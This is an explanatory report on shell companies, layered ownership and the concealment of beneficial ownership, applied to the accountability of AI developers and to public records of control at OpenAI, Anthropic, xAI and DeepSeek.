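# Shell companies, layered ownership and the accountability of AI developers

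## How an AI developer can be owned and controlled

Investors and founders often own the companies that build advanced AI systems, and the data centres where those systems run, through other legal entities. An investment fund might buy its shares through a company that exists only to hold them. That company might belong to a partnership, and a family trust might have a stake in the partnership. Most entities in such a chain can own property, sign contracts and be sued in their own names. Firms in shipping, property and banking have long used this structure, mostly for ordinary reasons. In AI, it raises the question of which entity is responsible when a system causes harm or a developer breaks a safety rule, and which people own or control that entity.

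Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes as widely used, has five elements: an actor, a forum to which the actor answers (such as a court or regulator), a relationship between the two, an account of the actor's conduct, and consequences. Layered ownership most directly affects the first element, because the forum may have to choose which of a dozen entities to treat as the actor.

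### The legal forms

The details below are for Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated; other jurisdictions have close equivalents. "Holding company" and "special-purpose vehicle" (SPV) are roles that any of the other forms can fill. A holding company's main business is owning other companies, and an SPV exists for one transaction or asset.

| Entity | Who owns it | Who decides | Who is liable for its debts |
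|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Shareholders | The board of directors | The corporation; shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | Members | The members, in proportion to their share of profits, unless their agreement names a manager | The LLC |
| Limited partnership | A general partner and limited partners | The general partner | The partnership, then the general partner |
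| Trust | A trustee holds the property for beneficiaries | The trustee, within the terms of the trust | The trustee in a traditional trust; the trust itself in a Delaware statutory trust |
| Holding company | Its own shareholders, members or partners | Its own board or manager, which also votes its shares in the companies below | The holding company, for its own debts and ordinarily not for those of the companies below |
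| SPV | The firm or investors behind the deal, or sometimes an unconnected trustee | A board or manager with narrow powers | The SPV, out of the asset it holds |

Delaware law sets default rules for control of a corporation, and founders can change many of them. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the corporation's business, every director must be a natural person, and holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove directors. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, but the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that business decisions generally rest with the board. The corporation's charter may let one class of shares elect particular directors and may give some directors more votes than others, so a founder with a small fraction of the shares can control the board. Delaware's test for a "controlling stockholder",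 which applies to deals between a company and its dominant owner, covers anyone with a majority of the votes, anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the voting power whose managerial authority gives them power equivalent to a majority holder's. Shareholders are not liable for the corporation's debts except, in the words of the Delaware Code, "by reason of their own conduct or acts".

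Some legal persons have no owners. A nonstock corporation, a common form for American charities, has members instead of shareholders, and they may have no votes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) that foundations have no owners and answer to a board. When a nonprofit like these is at the top of a commercial group, anyone tracing the group's ownership will find a list of board members instead of an owner.

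The LLC is even more flexible. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* allows a member or manager to delegate management of the business to an outsider. The delegation is irrevocable if its terms make it so, and it does not make the outsider a manager. A person can be a member without having voting rights, or without having any economic interest in the company.

In a limited partnership, the general partner formally manages the business and is personally liable for its obligations, while the limited partners are not liable. *Closely-Held Business Symposium* calls this division of liability the "heart and soul" of limited partnership law. The Delaware Code's chapter on *Limited Partnerships* softens the rule considerably. A general partner need not have any economic interest in the partnership, and may itself be a corporation or an LLC with little money in it. Creditors normally have to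 exhaust the partnership's assets before they can reach the general partner's. Limited partners who take part in control of the business can become liable, but only to outsiders who reasonably mistook them for general partners, and the Code lists many activities that do not count as taking part. A limited partner can therefore have real influence over the partnership without being liable for its debts, for example by advising the general partner, sitting on the board of a corporate general partner, or even causing the general partner to act or refrain from acting.

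In a trust, one party manages property for the benefit of another. A traditional trust has no legal personality, so a claimant sues the trustee. A statutory trust under the Delaware Code's *Treatment of Delaware Statutory Trusts* is normally a separate entity that a claimant can sue directly. Unless its governing document provides otherwise, neither the trustee nor the holders of interests in the trust are personally liable to outsiders. The holders can themselves be companies. Delaware law calls them "beneficial owners", a term that has a different meaning in money-laundering law.

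The Joint Forum's *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009), produced by international banking, securities and insurance supervisors, describes SPVs as usually acquiring and financing specific assets at the direction of a sponsoring firm. Many are bankruptcy remote, meaning that if the sponsor fails, its creditors cannot take the SPV's assets. Lawyers achieve this by restricting the SPV's purpose and debts, and by arranging its governance so that whoever decides whether it files for bankruptcy considers the SPV's interests and not the sponsor's. Many SPVs are also shell companies, which have few or no staff, operations or assets beyond those they were set up to hold. The term does not imply wrongdoing.

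### Four senses of owning

In everyday speech, people use "own" for four positions that the law distinguishes. The legal owner is whoever is named on the title or share register. An economic interest is a stake in the entity's gains and losses. Control is the power to direct the entity's decisions through votes, board appointments, contract or office, with or without a large economic stake. A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, regardless of whose name is on its papers. Open Ownership's *Beneficial ownership in law* explains that a company partway up the chain cannot be a beneficial owner because it is not a natural person.

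A hypothetical Delaware LLC holds a language model. Ann is its only member on paper, but she holds the membership as a nominee for Ben, who can have it back whenever he asks. Ben has sold the LLC's profits for the next ten years to Carla. On Ben's instructions, Ann has delegated running the business to Dev under an irrevocable management agreement. Ann is the legal owner, Ben is a beneficial owner, Carla holds the economic interest, and Dev is in control. The Delaware Code requires the LLC to keep a record of its members and managers, but that record needs to name only Ann, because Dev is only a delegate and Carla only a buyer of profits.

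FATF's definition of a beneficial owner includes people who exercise "ultimate effective control" by means other than ownership, so Dev would be a beneficial owner alongside Ben. A law that covered only large shareholders would miss him. FATF's examples of control without a large holding include shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior management, loan terms such as debt that converts into voting shares, a senior position, and close personal ties. A bank will rarely count as controlling a company merely because it lent the company money. Personal ties are the hardest of these to detect, and FATF concedes that routine collection of ownership data will seldom reveal them. Each country sets its own test, so Dev might have to appear on one country's register but not another's.

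### What there is to own

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, depends on several kinds of asset:

- Model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.
- Training compute, which is to say the specialised chips and the data centres that house them.
- Intellectual property, including patents, copyright in software and trade secrets about training methods.
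- Data, both the material for training and the records that users generate.
- Staff, whose employment contracts are with some particular entity.
- Permits and power supply: planning permissions, grid connections and electricity contracts.

No rule of company law requires one entity to hold all of an AI developer's assets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that model developers vary widely in corporate status, headcount and location, and in the money, data, computation and energy they use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats "AI infrastructure providers", which supply computing power, cloud services or data, separately from developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because the chain from model to compute to application to deployment crosses borders and no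 organisation holds all of it.

Those works are mostly about separate organisations, but the same division can exist within a single corporate group, where a shared brand makes it harder to notice. One subsidiary might hold the weights and patents and license them to a second, which employs the researchers and deals with customers. An SPV might own the chips and lease them to the group, while a further company holds the grid connection. Each company then has a different power. The holder of the weights can license or withdraw the model, and the owner of the chips may be able to end the lease if the group stops paying rent. A regulator may therefore know who owns "the developer" without knowing who can switch off the machines.

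### Ordinary reasons for layering

The most common motive is to isolate risk. A group that puts a data centre into a separate entity limits how much a fire, a lawsuit or an unpaid loan there can harm the rest of the business. If the entity is a bankruptcy-remote SPV, its lenders also have less reason to worry about the group's other creditors.

A separate entity can make borrowing easier, because a lender can assess one building, one lease and one stream of rent more easily than a whole technology company. The Joint Forum found that sponsors used SPVs to reach new sources of funding and borrow more cheaply, and in some cases to keep assets off their own balance sheets, which improved their financial ratios. Separate entities can also reduce tax. Partnerships and many LLCs avoid a separate layer of corporate tax because their income passes through to the owners, who pay the tax themselves.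 Groups may also place entities where tax rates are low. Two companies in a joint venture need an entity that neither wholly owns, with an agreement that divides the money and the votes as they choose.

FATF accepts that companies, trusts and partnerships play an "essential and legitimate role" in the economy, and the Joint Forum, writing just after the financial crisis, called the use of SPVs "not inherently problematic". FATF is concerned about people who hide their control, for example behind a nominee who never reveals who gives the instructions. The Joint Forum described confusion without any intent to conceal, in which some senior managers before the crisis did not know the full extent of their own firms' links and obligations to their SPVs. The number of entities is therefore a poor guide to concealment, because a single company with an undisclosed nominee can hide its owner completely,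 and a chain of ten companies may be slow to trace but hides nobody if every owner is on file.

### Four steps to holding a developer to account

A claimant or a regulator has to identify the responsible party, attribute the decision to it, reach it with legal process, and enforce a remedy. Layers of ownership can obstruct any one of these steps.

Identification means tracing a harmful event to a particular person or organisation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of identity systems for AI agents in China, points out that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant". Even a name may not be enough, because it can belong to a straw principal, a real legal person who fronts for the party actually responsible. Public filings often identify only the front. A Delaware certificate of incorporation, for example, must give the corporation's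 name, its registered agent and the number of shares it may issue, but need not name its shareholders.

Attribution concerns who made the decision that led to the harm, such as the choice to skip a test or release a model. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) discusses the first wave of American lawsuits against AI companies and argues that an AI system's output is a composite of many people's intentions. Courts can therefore, Hilbert argues, trace the chain of design decisions and divide liability according to how specific each actor's intent was and how foreseeable the result was. The method works best when it is clear who made each decision. In a corporate group, though, the same executives may hold posts in several entities, and a decision they made at one meeting could belong to the parent, the operating company or both.

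To sue a company, a claimant needs a court with authority over it and a way to deliver the legal papers. Delivering papers to a Delaware corporation is easy, even when outsiders don't know who owns it, because its registered agent in the state accepts them on its behalf. But its parent may be abroad and beyond the court's authority. In criminal cases, FATF has seen networks deliberately place company formation, assets, intermediaries and bank accounts in different countries, which leaves no single authority with all the information.

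Enforcement against an AI developer depends on what the defendant company owns and controls. A claimant can generally sue a company in its own name, and the owners stand to lose only their stake. *How to Count AIs* (2026) builds on this rule in proposing that AI agents act through a special kind of corporation. Courts make exceptions, known as piercing the corporate veil, where owners left the company with too little capital, mixed its assets with their own or used it to mask fraud. Limited liability also doesn't protect owners who directed the wrong themselves. Outside those exceptions, a claimant who wins a judgment against a company that leases its chips and licenses its model may recover very little. An order to withdraw a model may likewise achieve nothing if it binds only the company that employs the researchers, while a second company holds the weights and a third runs the servers.

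## How layers of entities hide who is in control

Layers of entities can hide control in two ways. Someone may keep outsiders from seeing any record of a crucial fact, such as an agreement that a named shareholder will take orders from another person. Or every fact may be on file, but in separate registers and contracts that nobody has a duty to put together. FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, studied 106 cases for *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018). The report warned that "visibility does not equate to transparency" and found that concealment schemes often "hide in plain sight" by looking like ordinary commerce.

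### Tracing a hypothetical developer

Suppose company D develops language models. A holding company owns 60% of D's shares, and an investment fund owns 60% of the holding company. The fund is a limited partnership. Person P controls its general partner and has put in 1% of the fund's capital. Investor S holds another 28.2% of D through six vehicles with 4.7% each, and employees hold the remaining 11.8%. Every share has one vote, and the general partner takes no extra cut of the profits.

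P's economic interest in D is the product of the stakes down the chain, 1% × 60% × 60% = 0.36%. But P also decides how the fund votes. The fund's majority stake lets it decide how the holding company votes, and the holding company's majority stake lets it elect D's board. Since the board runs the whole company, a control test treats all of D as P's.

| | Economic interest in D | Votes in D that they direct |
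|---|---|---|
| P | 0.36% | 60% |
| The fund's other investors | 35.64% | None |
| Other owners of the holding company | 24% | None |
| S | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Employees | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Multiplying stakes is the right way to work out who gains when D does well, but a poor way to find out who runs it. A rule based only on a 25% economic interest would miss P but include a passive investor who had supplied 70% of the fund's capital, because 70% of the fund's 36% interest is 25.2%. The gap between control and economic interest widens as layers are added. A person with 51% of each company in a chain of three controls the bottom company with an economic interest of about 13%, and in a chain of five with about 3.5%.

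*Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), applies an ownership test and a control test to the same structure. In its example, Mr Q holds indirect stakes of 20%, 16% and 2% in Company A through three other companies. His total of 38% makes him a beneficial owner under a 25% threshold, while his daughter's 24% falls just below it. The control test shows that she is his nominee, which brings their combined stake under his control to 62%, and that he has a veto in a company of which he owns only a tenth. The ownership test alone would have identified Mr Q but not P.

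### Control that needs no secrecy

P's position is normal for a fund manager, and P might even advertise it. An outsider who looks up the holding company's owner may find only the fund's name and assume that the pension funds or universities that supplied most of its money are in charge. Delaware's public certificate of limited partnership names the general partner, but if the general partner is an LLC, the LLC's own certificate need not name P. The partnership agreement and the LLC's operating agreement would show who is in control, but they are usually private. FATF lists the rights to look for in a partnership, including the power to appoint or remove partners, veto investment decisions, amend the agreement or dissolve the partnership.

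A trace that looks sound can identify the wrong controller if some shares carry extra votes. If one founder held the employees' 11.8% of D in shares with ten votes each, the founder would have 118 votes for every 88.2 held by everyone else. P would still have a majority of the holding company's votes, but would no longer control D. An outsider with a list of shareholdings would see a founder with a small minority stake. In Delaware, the outsider could look up the number of votes per share in the public corporate charter, but not who holds each class, because those names are in the company's stock ledger, which isn't public. Berkhout and Fernando describe an extreme version, the "golden share", which traditionally gives its holder a majority of the votes. Governments often kept one after privatising a company.

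A lender may have power over a company without appearing on its share register. Suppose that D borrows money to buy chips, and the loan agreement forbids it to sell its model weights, take on more debt or replace its chief executive without the lender's consent. These promises, called covenants, give the lender a veto over decisions that formally belong to D's board. If D breaks one, the lender may be able to demand immediate repayment. American lenders commonly file a public notice of their claim on a borrower's assets, but the notice does not set out the covenants, so an outsider would need the loan agreement to see them. Most covenants exist to protect the loan, and a right to block decisions is weaker than a right to make them. The lender comes closer to real control if it can convert the debt into voting shares or choose directors after a default. A management or supply contract can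 have similar effects, and an outsider would need to read that contract too.

Stacks of special purpose vehicles (SPVs) are common in the market for shares in private AI companies. Investors who cannot buy the shares directly buy an interest in an SPV that holds them, or in a second SPV that has an interest in the first. The AI company's share register shows only the SPV that holds the shares. To find the people behind it, an investigator would need the membership list and operating agreement of every SPV above it. The Information reported in 2026 that some of these arrangements had become so complex that it was unclear what the investors owned.

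*Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (2026), by the law professor Anat Alon-Beck on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that on 11 May 2026 OpenAI warned that unauthorised transfers of its equity through SPVs and similar arrangements may be invalid, and Anthropic declared that transfers its board had not approved were void. Alon-Beck argues that such companies had long benefited from SPVs and turned against them only as they prepared to sell shares to the public. SPVs put thousands of beneficial owners behind a much smaller number of "holders of record", and that number helps determine when American securities law requires a private company to make public disclosures.

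These layers of entities mostly obscure who stands to gain from a developer's success. Many of the investors have no shareholder rights in the developer, so they have no control over it. The manager of the SPVs matters more to the question of control, because he or she may be able to vote the shares held by several SPVs together.

### Splitting a stake to stay under a threshold

Ownership rules usually apply only above a set percentage. Each of S's six vehicles owns 4.7% of D, so none of them reaches a 5% or 25% threshold. An outsider sees six small investors with different names. The vehicles' membership lists, or S's voting instructions to them, would show that they belong to one person.

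Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect because S could divide the stake among more vehicles. S needs only two vehicles to stay below 25%, six to stay below 5%, and 29 to stay below 1%. A shell company typically costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, very little compared with the price of a large stake in an AI developer. Adding the holdings together works much better, since the total of 28.2% exceeds both thresholds however many vehicles S uses. FATF's guidance allows countries to count combined interests but does not require it, and banking and securities regulators' rules for doing so differ in whose holdings they combine.

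A total of 28.2% could give S a veto over some of D's decisions, though not control of D. If D's charter required 75% of the votes for a sale of the company, S could block the sale alone, because the holding company and the employees together would have only 71.8%.

If no law requires anyone to add up the six holdings, S can stay below the threshold even when each vehicle openly names S as its owner. But if the law does require aggregation, S has to hide the common ownership to stay below it. Small holdings are often innocent. FATF points out that under a 20% threshold a company with just six shareholders may have nobody to report, and a fund manager may have good tax reasons for using several vehicles.

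Some entities escape a share threshold because they have no shares. According to FATF, some company-formation firms have marketed companies without shares as a way to defeat disclosure rules. Berkhout and Fernando conclude that people can get around any ownership threshold, however low, by controlling an entity in other ways.

### Nominees, trusts and foreign chains

A nominee, like Ann in the earlier example, puts a real name on the record, which may satisfy an outsider who only checks that a name is there. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a cargo plane that Thai forces seized in Bangkok in 2009 with 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that had hired the plane was registered in New Zealand, and its sole director was a short-order cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A company-formation firm paid her fifteen dollars for each set of papers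 she signed, and she knew nothing of the weapons. New Zealand law required the company to name a director but not its real owner, so the trail to the owner ended with her.

If there is a nominee agreement, a power of attorney or a customer file at the formation firm, it can expose an arrangement like this. Transparency International U.S.'s *Exposing the Fraudsters* (2025) explains that most U.S. states ask for a company contact, who is often just the lawyer or agent who filed the papers, and that the agent need never learn who the owners are. Many nominees are legitimate and have a written contract that the company knows about. Where there is no paperwork, Berkhout and Fernando suggest looking for an owner who could not have afforded the company, has no relevant experience, or is the child or employee of someone who could be giving the orders.

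Nominees appeared in a large majority of the cases that FATF and Egmont Group studied. The beneficial owners usually combined layers of companies with intermediaries or stand-ins, and rarely kept control through a complicated structure alone. This suggests that much of the concealment occurs when one of the layers includes a person willing to front for somebody else. But the sample includes only schemes that authorities noticed, so it omits the most successful ones and cannot show how common nominees are among ordinary companies.

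When a trust owns shares, the register may show only the trustee, perhaps a professional firm that acts for hundreds of families. The trust deed sets the limits of the trustee's discretion. It may let the person who created the trust dismiss the trustee, or give a third person, known as a protector, a veto over major decisions. A private letter of wishes may also guide the trustee in practice. Unless the deed is public, a trust can hide both the people who benefit and the people with power over the trustee. The international standard for trusts, covered in FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024), is separate from the one for companies, so a country may have different disclosure rules for trusts and companies.

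Chains that cross borders can hide an owner even when each link is lawful. FATF gives the example of a company based in one jurisdiction, formed by a firm in a second, with a nominee director from a third and a corporate owner from a fourth. An outsider in the first country sees a foreign company's name. The next name may be in a register abroad, if the country keeps one and shares it, or only in the files of the firm that formed the company. Berkhout and Fernando argue that even the most complex structure exists for a reason that its owners should be able to explain, and they treat the lack of an adequate explanation as a warning sign.

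A Delaware lawsuit over shares in SpaceX, the rocket company and defence contractor, shows such a chain in unusual detail. Direct investors owned SpaceX shares, while indirect investors owned part of a middleman's fund, ProPublica explained in October 2025. One middleman, Iqbaljit Kahlon, testified that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors but found them "acceptable" if they came through entities in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. SpaceX's chief financial officer testified that the company had no formal policy and that he asked fund managers to stay away from Chinese ownership. When ProPublica described the testimony to 13 lawyers and other experts in March 2025, twelve said they had never heard of such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except to conceal Chinese ownership. The experts also offered a more innocent explanation,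 that SpaceX wanted to keep legal investments from attracting attention from the press and Congress. Foreign investors also often use Cayman entities to save tax.

One of the Chinese investments became public by accident in 2021, when a Chinese company, Leo Group, sent Kahlon 50 million dollars for a stake and then mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing. SpaceX cancelled the purchase after the Chinese business press picked up the story, and US senators Warren and Kim later raised the episode in a letter to the Defense Department. The investor list of Kahlon's firm became public in June 2026, after ProPublica asked the Delaware courts to unseal the records of the lawsuit. It contained hundreds of names, including at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, whose stakes ranged from 800,000 to 40 million dollars. The firm's lawyer said that the investors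 were passive limited partners and that a mailing address did not show where someone lived or was a citizen. The stakes were tiny fractions of SpaceX, and nothing on the list shows that these investors had any control.

Even this list did not include every ultimate owner. One entry, a Delaware LLC called HAL9001 Partners Fund I, had invested about 10 million dollars, but its ultimate owners remained unknown. To identify them, an investigator would have to start again with the LLC's own records.

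### How easy it is to buy an untraceable company

The devices that depend on secrecy need at least one entity whose owner nobody has recorded. To test how hard it is to get one, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants in 2010 and 2011 and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each email requested a confidential company and asked about the price and the required identity documents. International standards call for firms to identify their customers, and the researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo document. Replies that asked for weaker proof were partially compliant, and offers with no identity check were non-compliant.

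Of the firms' replies, including outright refusals, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The researchers ran a separate experiment on 1,722 American firms:

| | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that got no reply | 49.3% | 77.3% |
| Replies that asked for no identity document | 16.5% | 41.5% |
| Average number of approaches needed for an offer with no identity check | 12 | 10.9 |

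Only 10 of the American firms, about 0.6%, asked for certified identification. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most likely to offer an untraceable company. Tax havens did far better than their reputation suggests. A customer would need to approach about 25 firms there to be offered an untraceable company, compared with 8 in rich countries and 12 in developing ones. The researchers received no non-compliant offers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed article by Allred, Findley and colleagues from the same project, also found that firms in rich countries were less compliant than those in developing ones.

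The researchers randomly varied the emails to see whether firms responded to risk. A customer who claimed to work in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption got an offer with no identity check almost as easily as one from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. Emails that suggested a link to terrorist financing got fewer such offers. Telling firms about the international rules made little difference, but mentioning the US tax authority cut the share of American approaches that led to an offer with no identity check from 11.1% to 7.6%.

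Firms that did not reply might have been turning away suspicious customers, in which case the rules were working better than these figures suggest. To check, the researchers sent those firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% did not reply to that either, so suspicion probably explains little of the silence.

In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the earlier results with those from a second round of emails in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. The share of approaches that led to an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The team treats the decline as tentative because it found firms through web searches and the pool had changed between rounds. The results still give no sign that stricter rules had made untraceable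 companies harder to buy.

The experiment has clear limits as evidence about large companies. It measured how formation firms answered an email from a stranger who wanted one small company. The researchers did not buy any companies, so they could not see whether a firm would have asked for a passport before completing the sale, or whether a bank would have opened an account for the company. A major AI developer deals with large law firms, auditors, lenders and institutional investors, all of whom have reasons to ask who controls it.

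The findings matter more for the entities that hold a stake in a developer than for the developer itself. D's bankers may know its holding company well but know nothing about the owner of a vehicle with 4.7% of the shares. S needs only six such vehicles. At the rates in the American sample, S would have to write to about 65 formation firms to get them without showing a passport.

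## What the public record shows about who controls the leading AI developers

Public documents now show who chooses the board, or has the votes to choose it, at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, though the quality of the evidence varies. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, have both filed prospectuses, and American law makes a company liable for false statements in its prospectus. OpenAI has described its structure in announcements and in dealings with two state attorneys general. For DeepSeek, the main source is China's company register, which lists shareholders and partners but not the agreements between them.

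| Developer | Who chooses the board | Largest known holders | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Microsoft, about 27%; the Foundation, about 26% (October 2025) | Company statements; agreements with Delaware and California |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven directors; a shareholder vote in which the founders have a majority elects three | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4% (November 2026) | Prospectus and the contracts filed with it |
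| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Musk, about 82% of SpaceX's votes (June 2026) | SpaceX's preliminary prospectus |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, through his majority of the shares | Liang, an estimated 67% (November 2026) | Company register |

### OpenAI, from capped profits to a foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a limited partnership to raise money, and the general partner was an entity the nonprofit controlled. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. By 2023 the structure had more layers. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned a management company called OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the capped-profit business, OpenAI Global, LLC. A separate holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft owned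 a minority interest. OpenAI published a chart of this complex structure that correctly put the nonprofit's board at the top.

OpenAI's board had less control in practice than the chart suggested. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had agreed to go. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote, but it had supplied money and computing power and could hire the staff, none of which a chart of shareholdings would show.

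In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this chain with a simpler one. The capped-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Ordinary shares replaced the capped interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft disclosed a holding of about 27%. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) describes that figure as being on an as-converted diluted basis, which counts securities that could become shares as if they already had. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has since sold new shares, so the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages are probably lower now.

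Although Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI Group, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time, according to OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated further conditions before they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model.

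The OpenAI Foundation has no owners, and its directors choose their own successors. At the time of the recapitalisation, nearly all of them were also directors of the company they were supposed to oversee. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. An outsider can therefore identify who controls OpenAI, but has less reason to be confident that the Foundation would overrule the company in a dispute.

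OpenAI has not published a full list of its shareholders or its agreements with them, so the public cannot tell which investors can veto particular decisions. A prospectus would have to disclose some of this. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of one to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It had not decided when to list. The public cannot read a confidential draft until the company files it openly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

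### The fund that Altman controlled personally

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with 175 million dollars from Microsoft and other outside investors. Although the fund carried OpenAI's name and OpenAI described itself as its manager, Axios reported in February 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned it because he personally controlled its general partner.

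OpenAI said that it had chosen this arrangement to start the fund quickly, that the arrangement was meant to be temporary, and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. In a March 2024 filing with the SEC, the fund disclosed that control had passed from Altman to Ian Hathaway, one of its partners.

Altman was in the same position as the fund manager P in the earlier example, except that P had put in 1% of the money. The arrangement also separated the fund from OpenAI's governance, because Altman's power over it came from the general partner and not from his job. Dismissing him as chief executive did not in itself remove him from the fund. Nothing in the public record suggests that he misused this position. Anyone could find his name in the fund's regulatory filings, but few people had a reason to check who controlled a fund with OpenAI's name on it.

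### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has separated votes from economic interest more thoroughly than the other three developers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
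| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | An LLC whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although one of those seats needs a further approval. The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the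 prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Shareholders have no vote on these appointments.

The general shareholder vote elects the other three directors. The founders' LLC has 50.1% of that vote, so it can fill all three seats however everyone else votes. The seven founders' combined economic interest is much smaller, roughly 13% if they kept their shares through the offering. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of them held about 240 million shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion.

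The trust and the founders therefore control different decisions. The trust can replace most of the board. The founders can decide ordinary shareholder votes, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, and that the trust would come to run the company only if enough founders left. A regulator that asked who controls Anthropic and accepted a single name would get an incomplete answer.

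### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company. Nevada's records showed that it gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, but the change drew little attention until CNBC reported it more than a year later. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network that Musk already owned, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both purchases as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each. SpaceX therefore revised its past accounts as if the businesses had already been combined.

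Since the purchase, whoever controls SpaceX controls xAI. SpaceX's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. investingLive (2026) reported from the first version of the filing, in May 2026, that Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. SpaceX expected the sale of new shares to reduce this only to about 82.4%.

Class B shares carry ten votes each, so a person who held all of them and no Class A shares would have a majority of the votes with just over 9% of all shares. SpaceX's Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors on their own. Musk keeps that power as long as he has most of the Class B votes, however much of the company he owns.

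Investors could read all of this before they bought shares. In June, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX to protest that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice in the governance of the Company" (CII, 2026). CII also raised a bylaw that sends disputes to arbitration. Arbitration is normally private, so such a dispute would not leave a public court file like the one that exposed some of SpaceX's offshore investors.

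The prospectus shows much more clearly who controls xAI than who has a financial stake in it. Outside investors in SpaceX now also have an indirect stake in xAI, and many of them invested through funds whose members do not appear in the filing.

### DeepSeek's partnerships

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, took no outside investment until 2026, then raised money twice within a few months. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported in June that Liang would lead the first round himself. The second round became visible in November, when DeepSeek's operating company registered a new shareholder, a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan.

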